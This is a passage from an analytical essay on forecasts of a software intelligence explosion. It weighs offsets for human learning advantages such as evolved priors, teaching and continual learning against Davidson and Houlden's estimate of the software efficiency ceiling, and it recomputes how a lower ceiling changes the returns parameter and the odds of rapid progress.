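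Children seem to make similar inferences very early. Csibra and György Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy holds that children take eye contact, pointing and the special tone adults use with babies as signs that something worth learning is coming. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) describes one line of evidence, in which an adult switches on a lamp with her head. Children tend to use their heads too if she gives these signals, but otherwise they usually just switch on the lamp without copying her method.

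Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues measured a drawback of trusting a teacher in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011). At a science museum, they gave 85 children aged four to six a toy made of coloured pipes. It could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed reflection, but none of this was obvious. In one group, an adult said she would show how the toy worked and then made it squeak. In a second group, she did the same but broke off to deal with something she had forgotten. In a third, she made it squeak as if by accident, and in the last, she only looked at the toy. Each child then played alone.

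| What the adult did | Children | Play time (seconds) | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 25 | 119 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Taught it, then broke off | 20 | 180 | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| Squeaked by accident | 20 | 133 | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| Only looked at the toy | 20 | 206 | 6.2 | 1.15 |

The children who had a complete lesson found about 40% fewer of the other functions. Bonawitz and colleagues think this was a reasonable inference. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the toy only squeaks or that it also does something else, and that a teacher who knew of something else would show it nine times out of ten. A lesson that covers only the squeak should then make the child 91% sure that the toy does nothing else, while an accidental squeak should leave her at 50%.

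Zsoldos and Király repeated parts of the experiment with 148 preschoolers in Hungary and a similar toy. Children who had a lesson again tried fewer kinds of action, 4.4 compared with about 6 in the groups without one. The lesson didn't shorten their play, and the difference in the number of functions found was not statistically significant. In a new version, children found one function themselves before the adult told them that this was how to play with the toy. They tried 5.8 kinds of action and still spent about half their time on the function she had endorsed. The researchers replaced ten children who were unwilling or unable to find a function alone, which may have made learning by discovery look a little better than it is.

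Teachers can also limit the narrowing with their choice of words. According to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*, children copy pointless steps less faithfully after hearing "this is how she always does it" than after hearing "this is how we do it".

None of this seems hard for software to copy. The inference takes two lines to write down, and Zhu and colleagues describe a growing body of work on machine learners that take into account that a teacher chose their examples. Most machine learners still treat their examples as random draws, so they ignore the information in a good teacher's choices. If people get some of their efficiency from this kind of inference, developers have a good chance of closing that part of the gap between ASARA and the human learner.

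### Teaching on both sides of the estimate

The human baseline is a learner who had teachers, and Davidson and Houlden also count teaching as a gain for AI, as part of their estimated 3–300x gain from better data.

Both entries can be right. Suppose ordinary schooling lets a person learn with a tenth of the compute she would otherwise need, and ideal teaching would cut that by another factor of 30, the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range. AI with ideal teaching would get the 1 OOM that people already have and about 1.5 OOMs more. If AI could get only ordinary teaching, it would miss the 1.5 OOMs, and the right correction would be to remove the data-quality gain. An offset, of up to 1 OOM, would apply only if AI could not get even ordinary teaching. A sceptic who removes the gain and also subtracts an offset because AI will run out of good teachers counts the same doubt twice.

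AI already gets a lot of ordinary teaching through text. Language models have been trained on textbooks, worked solutions and answers to beginners' questions. For AI research, Forethought counts millions of posts about current methods and billions of lines of code. People wrote this material for human readers, so it may suit a machine learner badly, just as the honest example badly suited the learner that preferred small slopes. But a model gets nearly all of it, whereas a person has time for only a tiny fraction. As with a child's teachers, the estimate leaves out the labour behind this material.

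A teacher, unlike a textbook, can notice when a pupil is confused. Developers can replace some of that feedback with tasks that an expert sets and a program marks, and the expert doesn't need to be better at the tasks than the model. Forethought points out that people already set problems they can't solve but whose answers they can check. A model that solves one has done something that the people who set the problem couldn't have shown it.

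It is also easier to give AI a large number of examples to imitate than to give them to a child. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have 300 years of experience of the job within four months. The estimate assumes that employers would agree, but many currently refuse because their data sets them apart from competitors. Their refusal could delay AI in the wider economy, but a software intelligence explosion mainly needs data from AI research, which AI companies already own.

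### The paradigm tax

Inherited culture doesn't cover what AI newly invents. Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks uses the term "paradigm tax" for the disadvantage of working with techniques that nobody has written about yet.

The argument starts from the point when a company's AI systems, working without people, would make about as much research progress as its researchers would without recent AI. These systems would still need far more data than people to learn anything new, so they could not have learned the transformer well from the original paper alone. They would have relied on the tutorials, forum answers and code that people have produced since its invention. When AI replaces the transformer with something better, no such material will exist for the replacement, and AI could then fall back below the human level.

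Writing the method up and adding the paper to the next model's training data wouldn't help much, since a learner that needs thousands of varied examples gets little from one. AI would have to produce all of those examples. Forethought adds that models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text, and that training data written entirely by AI often does worse than a mixture of the two.

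Writing such a library seems to need a manageable amount of compute. Running a model with 10 trillion parameters takes about 2e13 FLOP per token, so a million documents of 1,000 tokens each would take 2e22 FLOP. If the AI thought for 1,000 tokens for every one it kept, that would be 2e25 FLOP, or 0.2% of ASARA's training run. Covering a thousand new techniques this way would take about twice the compute of one run, and later runs could reuse the documents.

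Knowing what to write is probably harder. The posts about the transformer record what thousands of people found when they tried it on different problems, including what broke. For a new technique, AI would have to run such experiments itself before it had anything useful to write. Forethought similarly points out that people understand general relativity much better today than Einstein did in 1917. A company could avoid this work by staying with familiar techniques, but giving up some promising new ones would also slow progress.

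Forethought expects the tax to disappear eventually, because once AI learns from as little data as people do, a short write-up will be enough to teach it a new method. AI might then adapt to new methods better than people, because it could read everything about a method at once and practise it in thousands of copies, gaining years of experience sooner than any person could.

### Can a handicap slow progress without stopping acceleration?

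Forethought argues that the tax would slow a software intelligence explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating, because it makes every stage harder by roughly the same amount. In its example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a bottleneck makes each stage take 50% longer, the stages take six months and one and a half months, so the second still takes a quarter as long as the first.

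The arithmetic is correct if the handicap stays the same, so the claim depends on whether it does. In this example, the handicap would have to grow fourfold between the two stages for the second to take as long as the first. The required growth is this large only because the example assumes very strong acceleration.

A slower-growing handicap is enough to stop a weaker explosion. In the simplest version of Davidson and Houlden's model, research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, where r is the returns parameter. If r is 2, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, and the handicap would have to grow by 41% per doubling to cancel the speed-up. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes only 11% less time, and the handicap would have to grow by 12% per doubling, or just under 50% per OOM of software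 progress.

The handicap would probably grow at first. AI's early inventions are likely to be variations on the transformer, so human writing would still help with them, but it would help less as methods moved away from what people knew. Suppose the handicap rises from nothing to 50% and r is 1.2. Acceleration would nearly stall if the whole rise happened within one OOM of progress. If it took three OOMs, each doubling would still take about 7% less time than the last. After that, human writing would no longer help at all, so its loss couldn't slow AI any further. Better learning methods would also shrink the handicap, which would make later stages even faster.

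So the claim mostly holds up, except possibly early in an explosion that was only barely accelerating. Forethought would be surprised if data bottlenecks made the explosion take more than twice as long, though this is a judgement and not a model's output. Doubling its length would still matter for the headline forecasts, because fitting ten years of progress into one year would then require an explosion that would otherwise have taken six months.

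One reader of the essay raised a more fundamental objection. AI needs good judgement about which ideas are promising if it is to direct research on a moving frontier, and because the frontier is new, it has to form that judgement from few examples. The reader therefore saw a good chance that, with a fixed stock of chips, AI progress can't accelerate much until AI learns about as efficiently as people. Forethought answers a similar worry by saying that people would keep doing the parts of the research with little data, and that AI working without people could get by through constant checking and a lot of thinking. Whether this would be enough probably depends on how much of research is judgement, which nobody has measured.

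If the reader is right, the ceiling stays where it is, but the explosion starts later and from a higher point, with less room to improve. AI that already learned nearly as efficiently as a person would have closed much of the gap of 2–6 orders of magnitude between ASARA and the human learner before the explosion began.

### How much to subtract

An offset of 0–0.5 OOMs for teaching and culture seems reasonable, though like the earlier ranges it is only illustrative. The offset would be 0 if AI learned as much from inherited text and reusable AI-written lessons as people learn from their teachers. It would be about 0.5 if producing the teaching material took twice as much compute as the learner's own training and no other run could reuse the material. A private tutor as powerful as the learner would add less than this.

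This range excludes most of the paradigm tax, which is a delay and so belongs in the estimate of how fast software improves. Some of the tax would become a permanent offset if AI always needed a large library for each new technique, but the loss would be close to zero for any technique that stayed in use for many training runs. Doubts about whether anyone can teach AI better than the best human teachers belong in Davidson and Houlden's data-quality range. Completely removing the gain from such teaching would lower the midpoint of the headroom by about 1.5 OOMs, three times the largest offset suggested here.

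## Learning throughout life without retraining

A researcher who learns a new programming language at 40 can still read, drive and do algebra afterwards. Her education has been one continuous process, and she never had to start over. By contrast, developers today usually train a language model, freeze its weights and release it, so nothing the model encounters in use changes its weights. To get a much better model, they often train a new one from random weights.

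Continual learning means learning new things while in use, without losing old skills or retraining from scratch. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines it more broadly as increasing competence over time, so a model that improves only by keeping better notes would also count. Researchers have traditionally focused on catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases old skills. They also study loss of plasticity, in which a network that has already learned a lot gets worse at learning new things.

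### Why new training overwrites old skills

A network stores its skills in shared weights. Training on new material moves each weight in whatever direction reduces the errors on that material, and nothing in the calculation protects what the weights already do. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), the changes usually aren't at right angles to the directions that matter for older material.

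A model with two weights can show the problem. Suppose it multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Its weights are 1 and 0, so it correctly answers 1 to the input (1, 0). A developer then trains it to answer 0 to the input (1, 1). Both inputs contribute equally to the error, so the standard training method changes both weights equally, to 0.5 and −0.5. The model now answers the new input correctly, but its answer to the old input has fallen from 1 to 0.5. If the new input had been (0, 1), training would not have changed the first weight, and the old answer would have stayed at 1.

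Weights of 1 and −1 give the right answer to both inputs, so the model could have learned both skills. Training that alternated between the two examples would have found those weights. In ordinary training, developers similarly shuffle the data so that the model keeps seeing every kind of material. Rehearsal extends this to later training by mixing old examples with the new ones. According to *Beyond Static Models* (2026), access to old data during training is the most reliable remedy so far. Restricting changes to a small part of the weights also reduces forgetting by more than it reduces the ability to learn. If the old data are gone, a model can sometimes write its own examples of what it used to know.

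Rehearsal costs compute. If each new example needs nine old ones beside it, learning costs ten times as much.

People forget too, and most adults couldn't pass their old school exams. But they rarely lose one skill because they learned another, and what they forget tends to fade gradually. Many neuroscientists think the brain protects memories by replaying recent experience during sleep. If so, the human baseline already includes the compute for this replay, because it covers 30 years of brain activity, including sleep.

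### Memory outside the weights

A model can also build on experience without changing its weights, and each way of storing what it learns has different limits:

- A long context lets the model reread everything in the current session word for word. The session's lessons disappear when it ends, unless the next session processes the same text again.
- Notes and summaries outlast the session, but they keep only what the model put into words.
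- Retrieval means searching a store of documents and giving the model the relevant ones. The store can be enormous, but a document is no help if the search misses it.
- Weights can hold skills and judgement that the model uses without looking anything up. They are less reliable for exact details, such as a client's phone number, and new training can overwrite them.

Patel argued in a June essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that the first three can't replace learning on the job. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated the models five out of ten. Their failure to improve bothered him more than their starting level. His editors became very good by noticing small things about what his audience liked, and nobody had to design a training programme for each part of their work.

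He compared using written instructions to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. One student tries to play, makes a mistake and leaves, and the teacher writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having touched the instrument, which won't work however good the notes become.

Patel accepted that models learn within a session. After he rewrote several paragraphs of an essay, a model began to make good suggestions for the next one, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Summaries of a session helped only partly. A coding assistant would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together because its summary left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

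### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success), has a more basic objection. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that intelligence means acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. A language model learns what people would say, and its weights don't change when a user's reply is unexpected. He thinks developers can't fix this by teaching everything in advance, because the world is too big. For example, a new employee has to learn the habits of particular clients and colleagues, which no general training set contains.

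Patel asked how anyone could learn from a goal as distant as building a successful company, which might bring a reward once in ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal difference learning, a method in which the learner keeps predicting how well things will turn out and learns whenever that prediction changes. Capturing a piece in chess raises the player's predicted chance of winning, so the method reinforces the capture long before the game ends. The learner also builds a model of how the world responds to its actions, which gives it far more to learn from than the reward alone. An AI could therefore learn much more from a month-long project than the single bit of whether the project succeeded.

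Sutton doesn't think standard training can do all this yet. He said it finds a solution to the problems the network has seen but doesn't favour solutions that will also work on new ones, and that catastrophic forgetting is an example of bad generalisation. But in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast about the company they founded to build agents that learn from experience, he calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps resetting a small share of a network's little-used units. Sutton and his colleagues designed the algorithm mainly to preserve plasticity, so it is weaker evidence about forgetting.

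Sutton is sceptical of language models, but his argument supports a high software ceiling. He wants a better algorithm, and he expects developers to copy an experienced agent and let the copy keep learning instead of retraining it on the internet. Patel expects AI to become much more valuable once it can learn this way. Both doubt that today's methods are enough, but their doubts are about when and how AI will reach the ceiling.

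### Whether more context would be enough

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks that existing methods may already provide most of what people gain by learning on the job. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that broad training gives a model more knowledge than any person, and that a long context works like a slightly weaker and shorter-lived form of learning on the job. He estimated that a million words would take him days or weeks to read. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day, reading that much would take about a month, and six months of hearing and reading would come to about 6 million words.

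Amodei's best example was programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read the code into its context. Patel replied that programmers are unusual because their work leaves a written record. Amodei took this as support for his view, since a model can do without on-the-job learning when the information is available as text. So they disagree about how much of a job people write down, or could write down. AI research seems to support Amodei's view because code and experiment logs make up much of its record, though researchers may never write down their sense of which ideas are worth trying.

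Patel also pointed out that contexts grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, then grew much less, and that users report worse results with very long contexts. Amodei said this can happen when a model is trained on short contexts and then run on long ones. He considers longer contexts an engineering problem, mostly one of fitting the model's record of every earlier token into the chips' memory. Second Thoughts is more skeptical, because current designs make longer contexts very expensive and can't set parts of their memory aside and bring them back when needed, as people do.

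For the software ceiling, the important difference between changing a model's weights and giving it a long context is how often each uses compute. Changing the weights takes compute once, and every copy can then use the result. With a long context, each session has to store and consult the whole record, even if developers reduce the processing. A model that relied on context for years of experience might use much more compute applying what it had learned than learning it.

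Others who replied to Patel expected progress in the weights themselves. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, compared with Patel's 2032. In the scenario, companies give their AI further training on recent work every week, then every day, until better methods replace this. The writer's main reason was that automated AI research would find such methods quickly. This assumes that AI can do the research without them.

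Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is unlike how people learn. He guessed that people mostly learn by noticing when something went well or badly and then adjusting. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt, but he regards both as differences of degree that are already shrinking.

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel asked why companies were building so many skills into their models if they were close to creating a learner that could pick up those skills unaided. Amodei answered in the interview that variety matters more than the particular skills. Early language models trained on narrow collections of text didn't generalise well, and GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the internet, did better. He expected varied practice tasks to have the same effect. He also saw a good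 chance that someone would solve continual learning within a year or two of February 2026.

### Learning in the weights so far

In 2025, researchers at MIT tested a "self-adapting" language model, which read a passage, wrote its own training material about it and then trained on that material. Reinforcement learning trained it to write material that led to better answers. Without seeing the passages again, the model answered about 47% of the questions on them correctly, compared with 33% before it had learned from them. Training directly on the passages gave almost no improvement. But the model still forgot some of what it had learned from earlier passages as it took in more.

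In November 2025, Google researchers tried to reduce forgetting more directly with an approach called Nested Learning. They treat a network as several learning processes that run at different speeds, so that fast-changing parts can absorb new material while slower parts preserve older skills. They used this approach to build a model called Hope and reported better results than standard designs on language modelling and long contexts. The models were small, and these results don't establish that a large one could work for years without forgetting.

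*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests methods that change the weights and methods that don't on the same sequences of tasks, including financial analysis, work as an agent and facts that change over time. It also notes that few studies limit a model to a handful of training steps and very little compute, although a deployed system would have to learn under roughly those conditions. A method that works only with extensive rehearsal could solve forgetting in a laboratory and still need far too much compute to run for every user.

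### The price of starting again

If a person needed 30 years of learning for each job and had to start again from birth every time, ten jobs would take 300 years. Similarly, a company that retrains from scratch for each of ten generations of AI uses ten times the compute of a single run. If a continual learner could achieve the same results with one run, retraining would use 1 order of magnitude (OOM) more compute than continual learning.

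That is an upper limit for ten equal runs, because software improves between generations. Suppose each generation's software is twice as efficient as the last. A learner that kept all its earlier training would have the equivalent of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., or about two runs with the latest software, so retraining from scratch would lose a factor of 2, or 0.3 OOMs. If efficiency rose tenfold each time, the old training would add only 11%, or 0.05 OOMs. Retraining loses less when software improves faster, because the discarded training used much less efficient software.

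Davidson and Houlden found that retraining hardly changes their forecast. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without it. Their estimate of how much ASARA would initially speed up research already allowed for training time, so this comparison covers only how retraining changes the later acceleration.

Retraining slows progress only a little because each doubling in the speed of progress requires just one extra doubling of software efficiency, to halve the training time. If software efficiency would otherwise have to double five times before progress doubled in speed, with retraining it has to double six times. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the delay at about 20%.

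When progress slows down, the company can lengthen its training runs again. With Davidson and Houlden's middle assumption about how much extra researchers help, and a returns parameter r of 2.5, each doubling of software takes 12% less time than the one before, or 10% less with retraining. With r at 0.6, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, or 12% longer with retraining. Every simulated explosion eventually slows down as it nears the ceiling, so retraining's effects on the acceleration and the slowdown largely cancel.

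Making training ten times shorter uses up one order of magnitude (OOM) of efficiency, as much as ten full retrainings do. The company recovers that efficiency when it has time for long runs again. So retraining lowers the capability of models trained in a hurry, but not the limit on how far software can improve.

A simpler simulation in the Forethought post produced a much longer delay. It began with a training run of 100 days and software already improving about ten times as fast as today's. Under one set of mid-range assumptions, the explosion took 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. Starting with a 30-day run instead, the explosion with retraining took 10 months. The 20% estimate is lower because it assumes companies will already have shortened their training runs as research sped up. In Davidson and Houlden's example, training ASARA takes about four months, so a company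 that reached ASARA suddenly could face a delay closer to the longer one.

Continual learning wouldn't remove most of that delay. In the simulation, the model already forgets nothing, and each day's training adds to what it has learned. Progress is slow at first because the better algorithms take time to add much to 100 days of earlier training. Forethought notes that a company could move faster with improvements that don't need a long training run, such as better tools and cheaper ways of running the model.

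### A missing algorithm or a lasting cost

The gap of 2–6 OOMs between ASARA and the human learner comes from comparing one training run with one lifetime, so it excludes the compute needed to retrain later generations. During that run, shuffling the data prevents most forgetting without extra compute. Humans' ability to learn continually therefore probably explains little of the gap. It remains unclear whether AI could ever learn with little compute from experience that arrives in order, which developers can't shuffle because it hasn't happened yet.

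The evidence favours the view that AI can't yet learn this way because it lacks the right algorithm. Patel remarked to Sutton that most mammals learn continually, while almost none can do mathematics. Since even squirrels have the ability, it can't require an especially large brain, and evolution had to fit the instructions for it into a genome. Developers could copy such a learning rule. They could also copy the trained agent, so AI could pass on skills in a way that people can't. Second Thoughts expresses doubt that developers could merge copies that had learned different jobs, but the ceiling on software improvement doesn't depend on merging them.

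Learning throughout life may still require a lasting increase in compute. By Davidson and Houlden's figures, the brain has about 100,000 synapses for every data point, so it may avoid overwriting old memories partly because it has plenty of room for new ones. AI that did the same might need a very large network in which only a few weights change at a time, which today's chips may handle inefficiently. Greenblatt similarly warned that learning as much from each example as a person does could take a lot of compute.

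An illustrative offset for lifelong learning is 0–1 OOM. It would be 0 if researchers found a low-compute way to update the weights without forgetting, and 1 OOM if even the best software had to spend nine-tenths of its learning compute on rehearsing or relearning old material. Rehearsing one old example for each new one would add 0.3 OOMs, and the true figure is probably no higher, since methods that change few weights already reduce forgetting without rehearsal. The range covers only the compute needed to keep old skills. Patel's editors also learned from very few examples, but that is data efficiency, and including it here would double-count part of the offset for evolved priors.

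## The totals with human advantages subtracted

The illustrative offsets are 0–2 OOMs for evolved priors, 0–1 for learning by acting, 0–0.5 for teaching and 0–1 for lifelong learning. Subtracting them from the midpoint of 11 OOMs leaves 6.5–11, but it is hard to tell whether the estimate already includes some allowance for them.

### A list that can only grow

Davidson asked people how efficiency could improve beyond the brain's and listed seven gains, each a multiplier of at least 3. Nothing in the list lowers the total, and each new idea raises both ends of the range, so the low end depends partly on how many ideas people had. Six of the gains have a low end of 3 and one has a low end of 10, which multiply to about 7,300, or 3.9 orders of magnitude.

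If the question had allowed for losses, a row might have gone below 1. The row on the brain's physical constraints is the most likely, because it mentions two disadvantages of AI chips. If its range were 0.3–100x instead of 3–100x, the low end of the total would fall by 1 OOM.

In the forum discussion of the estimate, Davidson defended the interviews as weak evidence because they could have turned up no large gains beyond the brain, but turned up several. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks the brain is close to optimal. But no answer to his question could have counted against AI, so the interviews don't show that the gains outweigh the losses. He also guessed that a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimate substantially. Asking the same experts what AI would lose would take little extra time.

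Most of the forum's criticism of the ranges was that they were too low or too narrow. One reader asked why the row for a better learning algorithm stops at 30x rather than 300x or 3 million, since the known physical limits barely constrain it. The reader also asked why better data could be worth 300x but not 3,000x, and worried that a formal model would make the forecast look better supported than it is. Davidson disagreed that the model was too complicated, but agreed that the learning-algorithm row was "especially ungrounded". That row covers all the improvements nobody has thought of yet. He included it because a reviewer had said there could be more of them, and leaving them out would have biased the estimate downwards.

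He also agreed that his simulations understate the uncertainty and so give too little weight to very large explosions. Davidson and Houlden now say that the gains from a better algorithm and from escaping the brain's constraints could plausibly exceed their upper estimates.

The reader who found the addition error in the total didn't think 14 OOMs was extreme either, since the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced. This seems right, and it is a reason to expect smaller gains when starting from a brain.

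These critics may be right about the top of the range, but that wouldn't weaken the case for offsets. Wider ranges would mostly raise the high end, where there is the least evidence, while accounting for the missing human advantages would lower both ends.

### What the cut from 14 to 10 covers

Arguably, the cut from 14 OOMs to 10, which Davidson and Houlden made partly for double counting, already accounts for the offsets. The midpoints of the seven gains add up to 8.9 OOMs, and the midpoint of the 4–10 range is 7, so the cut lowers the midpoint by about 1.9 OOMs. This is close to the sum of the four offsets' midpoints, 2.25 OOMs.

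But overlaps between the rows could account for most of the 1.9 OOM cut. Coordination, which describes teams rather than individual learners, contributes 0.74 OOMs at the middle of its range. A better learning algorithm, which overlaps with escaping the brain's constraints, contributes 0.98. Removing those two rows lowers the total to 7.2, which leaves only 0.2 OOMs of the cut for anything else. If the rows for more data and better data also overlap, that would account for the rest of the cut.

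The cut also differs from an offset, which would lower both ends of the range. It lowers the top and leaves the bottom at 4. If AI can't copy some of a person's evolved priors, the ceiling on software improvement is lower whether the other gains turn out to be large or small.

The history of the number suggests that 10 was a judgement about what sounded plausible. Davidson and Houlden first cut to 10 from the mistaken sum of 12. When the reader corrected the sum to 14, Davidson kept the 10 for the time being, so the deduction doubled from 2 OOMs to 4 with the same explanation. Such a judgement might already include a vague allowance, of unknown size, for things AI does worse. Subtracting the offsets in full could therefore double-count a little. The hardware offset is the most likely to be double-counted, since memory access already appears in one of the rows.

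### The revised totals

No published estimate of the software ceiling seems to subtract human learning advantages. The table does this for four offsets, each subtracted from both ends of the 6–16 OOM range. The last column assumes every value in the range is equally likely, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulations.

| Offsets subtracted (OOMs) | Range of headroom | Midpoint | Chance that headroom exceeds 10 OOMs |
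|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6–16 | 11 | 60% |
| 1 | 5–15 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 3–13 | 8 | 30% |
| 5 | 1–11 | 6 | 10% |

The upper ends of the four offsets add up to 4.5 OOMs. The last row adds 0.5 because the brain's hardware and software evolved together. Nobody has estimated the size of that offset, so the 0.5 is there only to round the total to 5. A total offset of 3 OOMs could come from the full 2 OOMs for evolved priors and 1 OOM from the rest.

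The offset for learning by acting is probably close to 0, the one for lifelong learning is probably no more than 0.3, and the upper end of the range for evolved priors is probably too pessimistic. A total of about 1 therefore seems more likely than 3, and most of it would come from evolved priors.

Offsets of 1, 3 and 5 would reduce the earlier figure of about 12 OOMs from Davidson and colleagues to 11, 9 and 7.

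The offsets are modest compared with the uncertainty already in the estimate, whose original range is 10 OOMs wide. Raising the assumed computing power of the brain from 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP per second lowers the total by 2 OOMs, as much as the largest single offset.

Even 6 OOMs of headroom would allow very large changes. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold increase in effective compute might be equivalent to 1,000 times as many AI copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A company that started with 30,000 AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed could end up with 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. Each one's lead over the top human expert would be about three times that expert's lead over a median one. In the model, though, software progress slows so much near the ceiling that a company with 6 OOMs of headroom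 would take a long time to use all of it.

### How the returns parameter depends on the ceiling

A lower ceiling also changes how fast software improves before reaching it, through the returns parameter r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. Once AI does the research, doubling software is equivalent to doubling the research workforce. Progress therefore accelerates if r is 2, because each doubling of effort doubles software twice and the next doubling of effort comes sooner, and slows if r is 0.5, because each doubling of effort produces only half a doubling of software.

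Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2. They start from Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency in image recognition doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers, and then adjust it in five steps:

- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also allows developers to train more capable models.
- They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run.
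- They lower it to 3, because compute for experiments would stop growing.
- They lower it to 1.7, because researchers have had the advantage of working with ever larger amounts of hardware. An OpenAI estimate that largely avoids this effect found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with 9 months in Epoch AI's.
- They lower it to 1.2, because returns get worse as software approaches its ceiling.

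Most of these steps involve a lot of judgement, and the range they use in the simulations is 0.4 to 3.6.

In the model, r falls linearly to zero at the ceiling. Progress accelerates while r is above 1 and slows once it is below 1. If r starts above 1, acceleration ends after software has covered 1 − 1/r of the distance to the ceiling, where r is the starting value. With a starting value of 1.2, that is one-sixth of the distance, or 1.8 OOMs if the ceiling is 11 OOMs away and 1.3 OOMs if it is 8 away.

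That difference of half an OOM matters little, because an explosion with r at 1.2 barely accelerates. Peak speed is only about 30% higher than the initial speed with 11 OOMs of headroom, and about 20% higher with 8. The ceiling matters much more if returns are high. With r starting at 2.4, peak speed is more than 50 times the initial speed with 11 OOMs of headroom and just under 20 times with 8.

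These speeds are based on the assumption that software doubles eight times for every year of overall AI progress. Davidson and Houlden don't state that figure, but it follows from their assumptions that software has recently doubled every three months and has contributed half of all progress.

**The second effect of a lower ceiling.** The last of the five adjustments to r uses the distance to the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden take software to be about 10 OOMs from its limits, so r loses 0.17 for every OOM. They expect about 3 OOMs of software progress by 2030, which brings r down from 1.7 by about 0.5. In general:

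r = 1.7 × (1 − 3/D)

D is the distance to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), when r is 1.7. A D of 10 gives an r of 1.2. If offsets of 3 OOMs reduce D to 7, r is 0.97 and the median explosion never accelerates. Davidson and Houlden don't draw this conclusion, because they never vary D in this step.

It isn't clear that D should be 10. The value of 1.7 seems to apply before those 3 OOMs of progress, but the headroom of 11 OOMs is measured from ASARA. When Davidson and Houlden simulate an explosion that begins with weaker AI, they add 3 OOMs and use a midpoint of 14. If D is 14, r is 1.34 when ASARA arrives, above their median. The table shows how offsets affect r on both readings.

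| Offsets subtracted (OOMs) | OOMs of acceleration if r starts at 1.2 | Starting r if D was 10 | Starting r if D was 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.13 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.97 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 1.13 |

The figure of 14 fits the rest of the estimate better. If software were only 10 OOMs from the ceiling before the 3 OOMs of progress, the headroom when ASARA arrived would be 7 OOMs instead of 11. With the figure of 14, r stays above 1 even after offsets of 5 OOMs, so the explosion is weaker but still accelerates at first.

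All of this assumes that r falls evenly, which Davidson and Houlden warn could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen much earlier, perhaps because large improvements need experiments that nobody has the compute to run. An explosion would then end far below the ceiling, and moving the ceiling by 3 OOMs would make no difference. Alternatively, returns might stay about the same until software is within 1 OOM of the ceiling. With r above 1, progress would then accelerate over 10 of the 11 OOMs, and an offset of 3 OOMs would shorten it by the full 3.

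Limits other than the ceiling can also stop an explosion. In the model, if there were no ceiling and r stayed above 1, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economics-inspired models suggest. Such growth requires the generation time, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, to fall rapidly towards zero. Some human advantages may matter more for generation time than for the ceiling. If AI had to learn some skills from experience that arrives in order and in real time, its generation time couldn't fall below the time that experience takes.

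### Running the model with a different ceiling

Davidson reran the simulations after the reader corrected the sum. He raised the top of the range for gains beyond the brain from 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs) to 16, which was higher than he thought likely, so the headroom became 6–22 OOMs. The chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year hardly changed, but the chance of fitting in more than ten years rose by about 10 percentage points, from roughly 15%.

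Another reader analyzed the forecast of ten years of progress within one year by changing one assumption at a time. With no ceiling, the chance was about 60%, roughly the chance that r starts above 1. With the ceiling restored and r fixed at a starting value of 3.6, the chance was also about 60%, roughly the chance that the headroom exceeds 10 orders of magnitude. If r stayed constant until software hit the ceiling, the chance was 33%.

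The reader concluded that an explosion needs some margin on both counts, perhaps a headroom of 11 OOMs and an r of 1.5. In Davidson and Houlden's ranges, the chances of these are 50% and about 40%. Multiplying them gives 20%, close to the 18% in the full simulation. For Davidson's rerun with the higher ceiling, the same rule gives 27%, a rise of 7 points where he found 10. The rule is crude but accurate enough to estimate the effect of offsets.

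Subtracting 1 OOM for human advantages would reduce the chance of ten years of AI progress in one year from about 20% to 16%. Subtracting 3 would reduce it to 8%, and subtracting 5 would reduce it to almost nothing. These figures leave r unchanged, as Davidson's rerun did. They would be lower if the lower ceiling also reduced the starting r.

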